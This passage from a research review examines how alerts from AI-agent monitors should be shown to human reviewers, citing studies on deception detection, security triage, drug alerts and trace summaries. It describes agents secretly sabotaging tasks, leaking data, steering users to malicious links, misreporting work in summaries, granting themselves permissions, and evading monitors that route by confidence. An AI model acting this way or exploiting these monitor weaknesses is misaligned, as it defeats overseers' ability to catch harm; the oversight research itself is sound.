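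The benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain than the harm from the fuller display. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine forms of help to compare, there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that at least one would look that good by luck. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than evidence with an explanation and verdicts. The harm in cases where the AI was wrong is harder to attribute to luck, because its p-value was below 0.001 and the researchers found it again with new people.

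Every form of help also made people slower. Search results alone added the most time, perhaps because people read all of them, and evidence also added a lot. By contrast, the ChatGPT explanations that Si and colleagues tested cut the time per claim by more than half. A company that shows only evidence may therefore need more reviewers.

DeepMind's debate display neither helped nor harmed, so people may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Si and colleagues had found that shorter arguments for and against a claim helped people when ChatGPT was wrong and hurt them when it was right. So DeepMind's result isn't good evidence against presenting both sides briefly.

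### What practice and pay changed

The researchers collected more ratings with the evidence display, enough for several people to vote on each sentence, to find out how well people and AI could do together. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

Practice probably accounts for some of those two points. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round with experienced raters, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. With routing, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence added almost nothing.

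In the same round, people who saw the fullest display, with evidence, explanation, verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1% for people with no help. A company that tests its alerts on new reviewers could easily choose a display that, a few months later, hinders them. This seems to conflict with the mammography studies, where experience protected people from bad advice. But those studies compared people with different amounts of experience, and here the unaided raters had improved so much that the AI could add little.

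*Human-AI Complementarity* also tested whether money would make people more careful. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters who were offered this bonus were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus), but not overall. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the explanation and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because a wrong route is easier to spot than a flaw in a plausible paragraph.

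### Routing when the problem is deception

Jain also directed the study by Xu and colleagues, which tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Most tested knowledge, reasoning or reading. Three of the sources contained conversations or agent traces, and people had to say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In Web of Lies, an assistant might be defending a false answer. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor might be trying to get a student to click a suspicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an agent doing office work might also be secretly carrying out a harmful task, such as leaking private information.

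The table shows how often the majority of three people was right, how often GPT-5-mini was right, and how often at least one of the two was right. The last figure is the highest accuracy that perfect routing between them could achieve. The total leaves out one source on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right.

| Questions | People | AI | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
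| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| All eight sources | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% |

Perfect routing would have added 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy. The best real method added 0.4, too little to distinguish from chance. People correctly answered 85 questions that the AI got wrong, but routing sent them only 9 of these because the AI was fairly confident about the rest. In the three deception sets, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. A company that sends people only the traces its monitor is unsure about could therefore miss sabotage that the monitor confidently judges harmless.

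The SHADE-Arena scores are worse than they look. About two thirds of those transcripts contained successful sabotage, so someone who called every one suspicious would have beaten both the people and the AI. The labels are also questionable, because the researchers counted a transcript as harmless if the agent hadn't completed the harmful task, which could include agents that tried and failed. A person who flagged a failed attempt would have been marked wrong. The researchers also removed the agents' private reasoning because it made the deception too easy to detect, so a reviewer who can read a monitor's full input may do better.

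People and the AI tended to catch different things. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address, and the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI caught sabotage inside routine work, such as a wrong amount in a payment. To catch the wrong payment, a reviewer would need to see the amount the agent was supposed to pay, even if nothing about the transfer looks odd.

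### Two answers, or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people on questions where the AI was unsure. One showed the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. When people voted, the gain was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the improvement came on questions that the AI had answered correctly. People adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time when its own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In the second case, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time and those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time. (The first figure isn't zero because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct.)

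Showing two candidate answers to an open question narrows the search, which may be why it helped where DeepMind's debate did not. Whether an agent is behaving suspiciously is a yes-or-no question, so showing both answers rules nothing out, and any help has to come from their order and the explanations.

This study offers some evidence for telling people what the AI suspects. In six cases, all truly deceptive, most people were wrong without help but right after seeing the AI's suggestions. The researchers think the AI's suspicion made people look again at behavior they would otherwise have dismissed. But six cases are very few, and they don't show how often such suggestions would lead people to judge a harmless trace deceptive.

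The other method split each question into about nine smaller ones. The AI answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts. But the method got all 17 deception cases in the test wrong, including 9 that most people had got right without help.

The AI had split the conversation's topic into questions and left out the question about the assistant's behavior. In one case, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The AI produced ten questions on topics such as weeds and deterring cats, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorized account, and the AI produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and checking payments.

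An alert that shows only evidence could fail in the same way. Suppose it lists the date on the audit log, the deletion command and the free space on the disk. A reviewer could confirm all three and close the case without considering whether anyone had asked the agent to delete that log. An alert that withholds the monitor's verdict should still state the question, such as "Did the agent do anything its instructions didn't allow?"

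### Selected evidence can mislead

Accurate quotes can still give a false impression. Suppose a monitor has classified the deletion of the log as an attempt to hide something. Its alert might show the engineer's instruction, the deletion, and the agent giving itself access to a protected folder ten steps later. If the monitor had classified the deletion as an accident, its alert might show the same instruction and deletion, along with a note in which the agent misunderstood which files the pattern would match. Every line in both alerts would be genuine, but the reviewer would still be likely to reach the monitor's conclusion, and she might be more confident in it because she seemed to have worked it out herself.

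DeepMind's evidence display carried some of this risk. The quotes came from a run of the checker that had reached the majority verdict, so the AI had selected them while reaching the conclusion that the display hid. Even so, the display did no detectable harm when that conclusion was wrong. The researchers suggest that the quotes may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. They had also trained the checker to look for both contradictions and support, and people could search the web themselves. They didn't vary how the AI selected the quotes, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm one-sided evidence would do.

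Numbers in evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues hid where their evidence documents came from, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. One wrote of "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified the sources. Similarly, a line such as "the agent modified 412 files" could make an alert look serious when that number is normal for the task.

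One possible remedy is for the monitor to choose its quotes before it writes a conclusion. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way and cites earlier research in which models that picked evidence first made fewer unsupported claims. The quotes are then more likely to support the text, but they could still be one-sided. A company could also require certain items in every alert of a given type. If every deletion alert had to include the instruction, the command and the agent's last note before the command, the monitor couldn't leave out the note that suggests an accident.

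### When the verdict can stay

Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant that shows its verdicts, and it still helped. The task was to check debt cases for default judgment, which is a ruling for the side that sued when the other side doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. The assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the passages behind it in the original documents. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

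No group saw the highlighted passages without the recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether the recommendations helped or the passages alone accounted for the result. The paper cites an earlier study of 206 law students that suggests the passages were responsible. When AI highlighted legal complaints, the students needed 30% less time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

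The court's questions are also unusually easy to check. They are whether the file contains a signed declaration and whether the date of the last payment falls within the four-year limit. A reviewer who doubts the verdict can look at the highlighted line. In the deleted-log case, an alert could likewise state that the file was newer than the limit and highlight the date, but leave the reviewer to judge the motive, which would preserve most of the time saved.

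### The reviewer knows there was an alarm

Fact-checkers who saw only DeepMind's evidence didn't know whether the AI had judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. But a reviewer who opens an alert already knows that the monitor found something suspicious, even if the designer hides the score, the category and the reasons. How much this influences her probably depends on what share of alerts she knows to be real. A flag alone is close to a verdict if nine in ten are real, but shouldn't persuade her of much if only one in a hundred is.

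A company could hide from the reviewer which traces were flagged by mixing in some that weren't. For Monitor B, adding one unflagged trace for every alert would raise the review time from 27 hours to about 53 and lower the share of real cases from 37.5% to about 19%. Adding one unflagged trace for every four alerts would raise the review time to only 33 hours, but the reviewer would know that 80% of her cases were flagged and could reasonably treat them all as alarms. Like discarded cases opened at random, the unflagged traces would rarely reveal harm that the monitor had missed.

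Hiding the kind of harm the monitor flagged is easier, but this also has a drawback. A reviewer who doesn't know that the alert is about a deletion may keep looking past it and notice the permission change ten steps later, but she may also spend twenty minutes on a harmless network request. The evidence also reveals much of what is hidden. If an alert quotes a deletion command and the date of an audit log, the reviewer can probably guess the category without the heading "Deletion of audit logs".

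## Adding the context needed to check an alarm

The deletion command and the date on the audit log show what the agent did, but not whether it was a problem. The folder might belong to a test system whose logs nobody needs, or the engineer might have approved the deletion in an earlier conversation. The alert would then be a benign trigger, which means it accurately reports something harmless. The reviewer can't recognize a benign trigger from the flagged event alone, because the event doesn't include the request, permission or routine that explains the agent's action.

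### Right decisions without the right reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center six real cases from their own workplace. With 30 minutes and their usual tools, the analysts decided whether each alarm was real and wrote down why.

| What set off the alarm | Type of alarm | Right decision (of 12 analysts) | Right decision and right explanation |
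|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled scan for security weaknesses | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False | 11 | 1 |
| A computer contacting a server that controls malware | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connection checks | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages from an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False | 9 | 3 |
| A malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. They gave a reason for 57 of those 60, but only 22 of the reasons (39%) identified the actual cause. (The paper's total is 22, but its counts by case add up to 23.) The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every alarm false would have scored 67%.

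The scheduled scan shows how one fact can make an alarm easy to judge. A scanner probes many machines for weaknesses, as an intruder might, and this one produced 2,034 logged events in four hours. The company keeps a database of each machine's purpose, which listed this one as the scanner. Moosmann and colleagues rated the case as trivial for anyone who knew that, but as needing further analysis otherwise. All 12 analysts judged it correctly. Most also judged the developers' traffic correctly, but the logs didn't explain the business reason for it, and some analysts admitted that it had just felt normal. An analyst who relies on that feeling may also dismiss an intruder whose traffic looks the same.

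Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Someone with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, and someone who rated their own ability as low gave several good ones. One confident analyst finished in 18 minutes and was among the three worst. The three best came from IT support, networking and software development, and all compared the logs with the database of machines. Twelve people are too few to show that experience doesn't help. Some may also have known the reason but explained it badly, as they had only about five minutes per case.

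Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database, and they had not found it in time. If the alert had shown the machine's role next to the alarm, they would not have had to search for it.

Context can also be wrong for a particular case. The paper counts the Windows connection checks as a false alarm because such checks are normal for Windows computers. But according to a footnote, this machine should never have made them, and the alarm was true.

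### How analysts check an alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centers about how they decide whether an alarm is real. The analysts said they compared the alarm with what they knew about the network and its owner. They would ask whether the activity was still going on, or which programs were running on the server at the time.

The deciding fact was often about the organization rather than about security. One customer sold furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also the database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack that slips such commands into a website. Another team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. One analyst had to learn that a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because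 its staff worked a different week. Heavy traffic to an outside company made sense once analysts discovered that their customer had just bought that company.

From the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five qualities that an alarm should have:

- **Reliable:** it rarely goes off without a real event, and benign triggers count separately from the tool's own mistakes.
- **Explainable:** it gives the reason it went off. Analysts complained of tools that offered one generic sentence.
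- **Analytical:** it supports the questions that experienced analysts ask.
- **Contextual:** it includes facts about the machine, the network and the business, such as working hours.
- **Transferable:** the organization can adapt it to its own systems.

The study did not compare alarms with these qualities to alarms without them. Some facts may also be unavailable. Analysts who worked for government customers sometimes lacked clearance to see the network diagrams they needed. Others had the opposite problem, and one said the system that collects all the security data sometimes gave "too much information".

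### Collecting the facts automatically

A tool can gather the facts before the analyst asks for them. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, first watched how analysts worked without such a tool. Five junior analysts at a commercial security operations center thought aloud as they investigated 200 alerts. Two people investigated each alert, for a total of 400 investigations. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers staged the attacks behind 22 of the alerts.

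In 97% of investigations, the analysts looked up the behavior of the machine involved. They checked what the detection rule was meant to detect, or whether there were related alerts, in only about half. They often relied on memory. For example, one said that an attempt to guess passwords "happens quite often". Kersten and colleagues saw only one case in which an analyst looked up how often an alert had occurred before.

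The researchers then built a panel that appears above the list of alerts. Its four tabs cover why the alert went off and whether it concerns this customer, related alerts, the machine involved, and evidence of an attack. The panel fills in simple facts and offers ready-made searches for others, such as how often the same alert has gone off. About a year after the first experiment, four new junior analysts used the panel on 18 of the alerts from that experiment, in 36 investigations.

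With the panel, analysts checked the rule in all 36 investigations and checked related alerts in 32. The median number of steps fell from 8 to 5.5 for alerts about attacks, but did not fall for harmless alerts. One analyst found that no connection had succeeded, which was enough to close the case, but kept researching the supposed attacker. A safety reviewer whose alerts are mostly false might therefore make better-informed decisions with such a panel but not get through her queue any faster.

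The comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign analysts to the two conditions at random, and they told the second group to use the panel. They also don't report whether that group's decisions were more accurate. They cite their earlier study, in which following the same four steps raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. An analyst who is right 70% of the time would then be right about 86% of the time.

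### What a drug warning should contain

Hospital software also raises accurate alerts that don't matter for the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists at a German university hospital check 647 drug alerts, nearly all of which the software had marked as severe. The pharmacists judged 535 correct in content, but only 105 of those relevant to the patient. Of the 542 alerts they rejected, 430 were accurate.

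For example, the software warned that candesartan and spironolactone, two blood pressure drugs, can together raise potassium to a dangerous level. This is true, but the pharmacists rated the alert as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. If the alert showed the latest potassium result, a doctor could reach the same conclusion without opening the patient's record. She might still test again later, since a normal result today doesn't rule out a rise next week.

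Malone, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Clinical Decision Support Conference Series*, report what a group of US experts thought such alerts should include. The experts met in 2013 and 2014, and their advice on layout and content also appeared in *Recommendations to improve the usability of drug-drug interaction clinical decision support alerts* (Payne, Hines and colleagues, 2015). They recommended seven components:

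1. the drugs involved
2. how serious the interaction is, in no more than three categories
3. what could happen to the patient
4. the mechanism, meaning how one drug affects the other
5. facts about the patient or the treatment that change the risk, such as age, dose or other illnesses
6. one or more suggested actions
7. the strength and source of the evidence

The alert includes the mechanism so that a doctor can choose a replacement drug that avoids the problem. In the deleted-log case, the mechanism might be a file pattern that matched too many files, and a reviewer who knew this would know what to fix. The experts also noted that a system can either display patient facts or use them to decide whether to show the alert at all. Reading the potassium result takes the doctor a few seconds. Suppressing the alert because of that result saves her the time, but leaves her with no warning if the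 result is out of date.

Seven components can easily add up to too much text. The experts proposed showing the most critical ones first and the rest on demand, and asked for tests to determine which are most critical. They had found few studies on the design of drug warnings, so the list is informed opinion rather than an experimental result.

### Moving patient facts into the alert

*Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency and reduces prescribing errors* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) tested some of these ideas in a simulation. Twenty prescribers from a US veterans' hospital, most of them doctors, treated three fictional patients twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the hospital's usual alerts and once with redesigned ones. Half started with each version.

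The redesigned alerts showed the risks in a table, along with details of the patient's earlier reactions to a drug. With the old alerts, those details appeared only in the patient's record. The median number of prescribing errors fell from 4 to 2, out of a possible 11. In the one scenario the researchers timed, prescribers spent a median of 56 seconds on the new alerts and 85 on the old ones, although they had used the old design for years and had no training on the new one.

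We can't attribute the improvement to the patient facts alone, because Russ and colleagues changed several things at once. The old alerts sometimes hid warnings below the visible part of the window, and six of the 20 prescribers missed warnings this way. The new window grew to fit its text and no longer showed the same warning twice. The redesign also caused some new problems. Two people canceled an order they meant to place, and three needed help to get past their first alert because the "Accept" button stayed inactive until they typed a reason.

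The prescribers made half as many errors with the new alerts, but they didn't rate the alerts as significantly more useful or their own performance as significantly better. A company that chose between the two designs by asking its reviewers could have missed most of the benefit.

### Facts that clinicians still have to look for

More recent studies are better at showing which facts are missing than how to present them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert for the Management of Hypertension in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) recorded what doctors did with 1,243 alerts that recommended a change in treatment. They overrode 742, and in 650 of those cases (88%) they gave as their reason that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. But if the answers were honest,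 most of these doctors wanted a fact that the alert hadn't given them and were not rejecting the advice. Of the three steps they listed, a better alert could have done only the chart review for them.

Responses to the same warning can also differ widely with a single fact about the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts about patients whose genes affect how they respond to common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians accepted nearly 63% of the alerts overall, but 96.1% when the patient had never taken such a drug. The gap may arise because earlier use without trouble is some evidence that the patient can tolerate these drugs.

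If nobody yet knows the fact that would settle the matter, an alert can prompt someone to find it. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (2026) studied warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians mostly responded by ordering a heart tracing, and changed the medication of only 3 of 154 patients. All three had a clearly abnormal tracing. The researchers thought clinicians had missed some chances to switch to safer drugs, but the three cases show how an alert can be more useful when it suggests a check instead of a conclusion.

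A suggested action can do harm if the system enforces it too strongly. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, describes an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a blood thinner with a certain antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

Designers still use trial and error to decide how much text an alert should contain. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing in Pediatric Acute Respiratory Tract Infections* (2026) tested an alert about strep throat on 12 people in four rounds. The first three participants found its advice unclear, so the designers added reasons and clearer options. The next group found it too wordy, so the designers shortened it. Participants' average time fell from 86 seconds in the first round to 65 in the last. This is a sensible way to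 improve an alert, but each round had so few people that differences between participants could explain the gain. None of these recent studies randomly assigned clinicians to alerts that differed only in the facts they contained.

### Context for an AI agent's actions

These findings come from studies of security analysts and clinicians, so applying them to AI oversight is an inference. None of the studies measured whether extra context helps a person judge what an AI agent did. The closest evidence on agents is Zhong and colleagues' collection of reports, in which some permission prompts gave users too little information to decide.

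Agent alerts may also differ from drug alerts because a drug can't falsify a patient's potassium reading, while an agent may have written some of the context itself. It could have left a note saying that the user had approved the deletion, or changed the settings that record its permissions. The alert should therefore take its context from records that the agent can't edit.

With that caution, the work in security and medicine suggests six items.

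| Context | Decision it informs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Whether anyone asked for the action | A broad request can make a harmful action look authorized |
| The permissions granted | Whether the agent went beyond its authority | The reviewer may accept anything that the permissions allowed |
| What is normal for this task | Whether the action needs a special explanation | Misconduct that happens often looks normal |
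| Whether the action can be undone | How fast to respond, and how | A backup can make sabotage seem unimportant |
| What the action affected | How serious the damage is and whom to warn | A small loss can distract from a serious motive |
| Similar past alerts and their outcomes | How likely the alarm is to be real | Past dismissals teach reviewers to dismiss |

The alert should quote the instruction word for word, because a summary could drop the phrase "older than 30 days", which is the only part that makes the deletion wrong. Some monitors read only the agent's output, so the alert system may have to fetch the instruction from the logs. The alert should also show whether the engineer typed the instruction or the agent found it in a web page or file, since these may contain instructions from strangers.

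The monitor should show who granted each permission and when, because an agent with write access to a protected folder may have given itself that access a minute earlier. Permissions are also often wider than the task requires, so an agent can have permission to do something the user would never have wanted.

When a monitor shows the reviewer what is normal, what it compares the action with matters most. Deleting files is normal for cleanup agents in general, but this agent may never have deleted an audit log before. Similarly, the Windows checks in Moosmann's study were normal for most computers but not for the one that made them. Comparing an agent only with its own history can also mislead, because an agent that has misbehaved on every run so far will look normal.

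The reviewer should use the facts about damage to decide how urgently to act, not to judge the agent's intent. If the company can restore the audit log in five minutes, she doesn't need to wake anyone up. But an agent that tried to hide its actions is just as worrying when the attempt fails. "Backup exists" can also be misleading, because the backup may be older than the entries that matter, and no backup can undo the copying of a secret key to the internet.

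Past alerts are probably the most tempting item to add and the easiest to misuse. Suppose 10 of the last 100 deletion alerts were real, but reviewers wrongly dismissed 5 of them. The next alert will show a 5% rate of real alarms, when the true rate is 10%. If the lower number makes reviewers less careful, and they recognize only 3 of the 10 real cases in the next 100 alerts, the rate shown for those alerts will be 3%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes a similar danger in hospitals, where clinicians can get so used to overriding false alerts that they overlook true ones.

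That study's method suggests a partial remedy. It uses records that the patient tolerates the drug to find false allergy alerts, and these are better evidence than a record that a doctor once dismissed the warning. A safety alert could likewise show fully investigated cases separately from those that a reviewer closed after a glance. "Of 20 similar alerts that we investigated fully, 3 were real" is more trustworthy than "97 of the last 100 were dismissed", if the company chose some of the 20 at random.

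The alert should also give the reason for each past decision. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that other users often can't see why a clinician overrode an alert. A reviewer who reads "harmless, the nightly cleanup script did this" can check whether the same script was running this time. If she reads only "harmless", she can either copy the decision or ignore it.

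### Choosing which facts come first

All six items together could fill a screen, so the designer has to put some of them behind a link. A fact belongs at the top if it is much more common among real alarms than false ones, or the reverse. Suppose that 10 of 100 deletion alarms are real. The user's instruction clearly covers the deleted file in 80 of the 90 false alarms but only 1 of the 10 real ones. Reading the instruction would change the chance that an alarm is real from 10% to about 1% (1 of 81) if it covers the file, or to 47% (9 of 19) if it doesn't. Reading the number of files in the folder might take just as long and leave the chance at 10%.

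The most useful fact depends on the type of alarm. For a deletion, it may be the instruction; for unusual network traffic, the machine's role; and for a settings change, who authorized it. A company could find out by reviewing alerts it has fully investigated and noting which fact settled each one.

The alert should also show when a fact is missing. If it leaves out the line about backups, the reviewer may not think to ask, or may assume that somebody has checked. With the line "Backup: not checked", she can see that she needs to find out whether a backup exists.

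## Presenting a long record of an AI agent's actions

Even an alert with well-chosen context shows only a few of the agent's steps, and it may leave out the one that settles the case. Reading the whole trace can take hours. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions that averaged about 54,000 tokens, or very roughly 40,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an average session would take nearly three hours to read, and the longest would take about 17 hours. A team with 50 such traces a week would need three or four people to read them full time.

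A summary takes a minute to read, but whoever writes it has to decide which steps matter. If the deleted-log trace has 40 steps, the summary might be: "The agent listed the log folder, deleted the old logs and confirmed that the disk had free space." This is true but doesn't mention the audit log.

### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Coding agents usually finish with a message about what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 real sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model asked to infer the kinds of action the agent had taken from the message alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

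The first figure somewhat overstates how much the messages leave out, because each statement could count toward only one action. If an agent ran the tests ten times and wrote "I ran the tests", nine runs counted as omitted. Users also don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. But the messages were no less complete in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent, so a user can't identify a bad session by how much its messages omit.

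The further the agents departed from their stated plans, the more their messages resembled the plans rather than what the agents did. In the deleted-log case, the agent might plan to delete logs older than 30 days, also delete a newer log, and then report "Deleted all logs older than 30 days".

A monitor could compare the message with the log, but it would have to be hard to fool. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether the log supported statements that simple matching rules couldn't place. In a sample of 99 statements, a human reader found 63 unsupported, and the model accepted 37 of those 63, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

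Developers often rely on the plan too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks. When they reviewed its work afterwards, many treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the changes for anything odd, or trusted the agent when it used a library they didn't know.

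Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. But a plan is least useful as a record when the agent has departed from it, and those are the cases a safety reviewer most needs to know about. The reviewer is also at a disadvantage because, unlike the developers, she didn't give the agent its task.

### Three shorter displays

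*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying a trace in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web. The system's standard display shows the plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

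In the first study, people ran the agent with this display, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Many of the errors were small but changed the outcome. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In another task, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser showed only two. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and some struggled to follow it again after doing something else.

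The second study compared three shorter displays. In each, people could click parts of the summary to see screenshots and could also open the original trace.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order, as boxes joined by arrows | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A paragraph about the answer and how the agent reached it, with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 6.5 minutes |
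| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is tentative because each display had its own tasks, and the tasks for the specification may have been easier. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the deleted-log case would also look reasonable, since it would show the agent listing the files, deleting the old logs and checking the disk. A checklist would include "deleted only logs older than 30 days", which the reviewer could check against the files.

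Participants also liked the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, for instance, the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which could change the price. But some found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events, and they turned to the original trace twice as often as with the flowchart.

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was uncertain whether it had, and a red cross meant the agent had contradicted it. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and the standard display for the other four.

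The researchers reported the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. This puts seconds and ratings on the same scale. For two separate sets of judgments, the formula is:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is the pooled standard deviation within the two sets, and N is the total number of judgments. The last factor corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect in small samples. People who caught a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. With s at about 61.7 and N at 26, g is −41.2 / 61.7 × 0.97, or −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

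| Measure | Standard display | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, it ranges from a large speedup to a slight slowdown. For confidence, it barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgments by one person as if each came from a different person. Twelve participants are enough to find out how a display misleads people and to choose a design for a larger test, but too few to measure a small or medium effect reliably.

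The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but were more confident about the 11 they missed when they used the new one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, since people wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

The green checks may be partly to blame. The researchers placed them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green check even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A safety alert that relied on the agent's account in the same way would let the agent certify its own conduct.

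Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) had more success with a diagram in *From Watching to Steering*. They interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agents' summaries and preferred to see observable actions. The researchers then built an interactive diagram that leads from an overview of the trace to the details of each step. In a user study, people understood the agent's work more accurately and quickly with the diagram than with ordinary logs. This is consistent with the flowchart's poor result, because a diagram can be better than a raw log and still worse than a list of requirements.

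### Checks that could not reveal the problem

A reviewer can examine an agent's work at length without looking at the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had to pass these checks to finish, but knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

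| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.1 |
| Build class attendance lists | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.1 |
| Show each machine's status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.3 |
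| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.8 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.5 |

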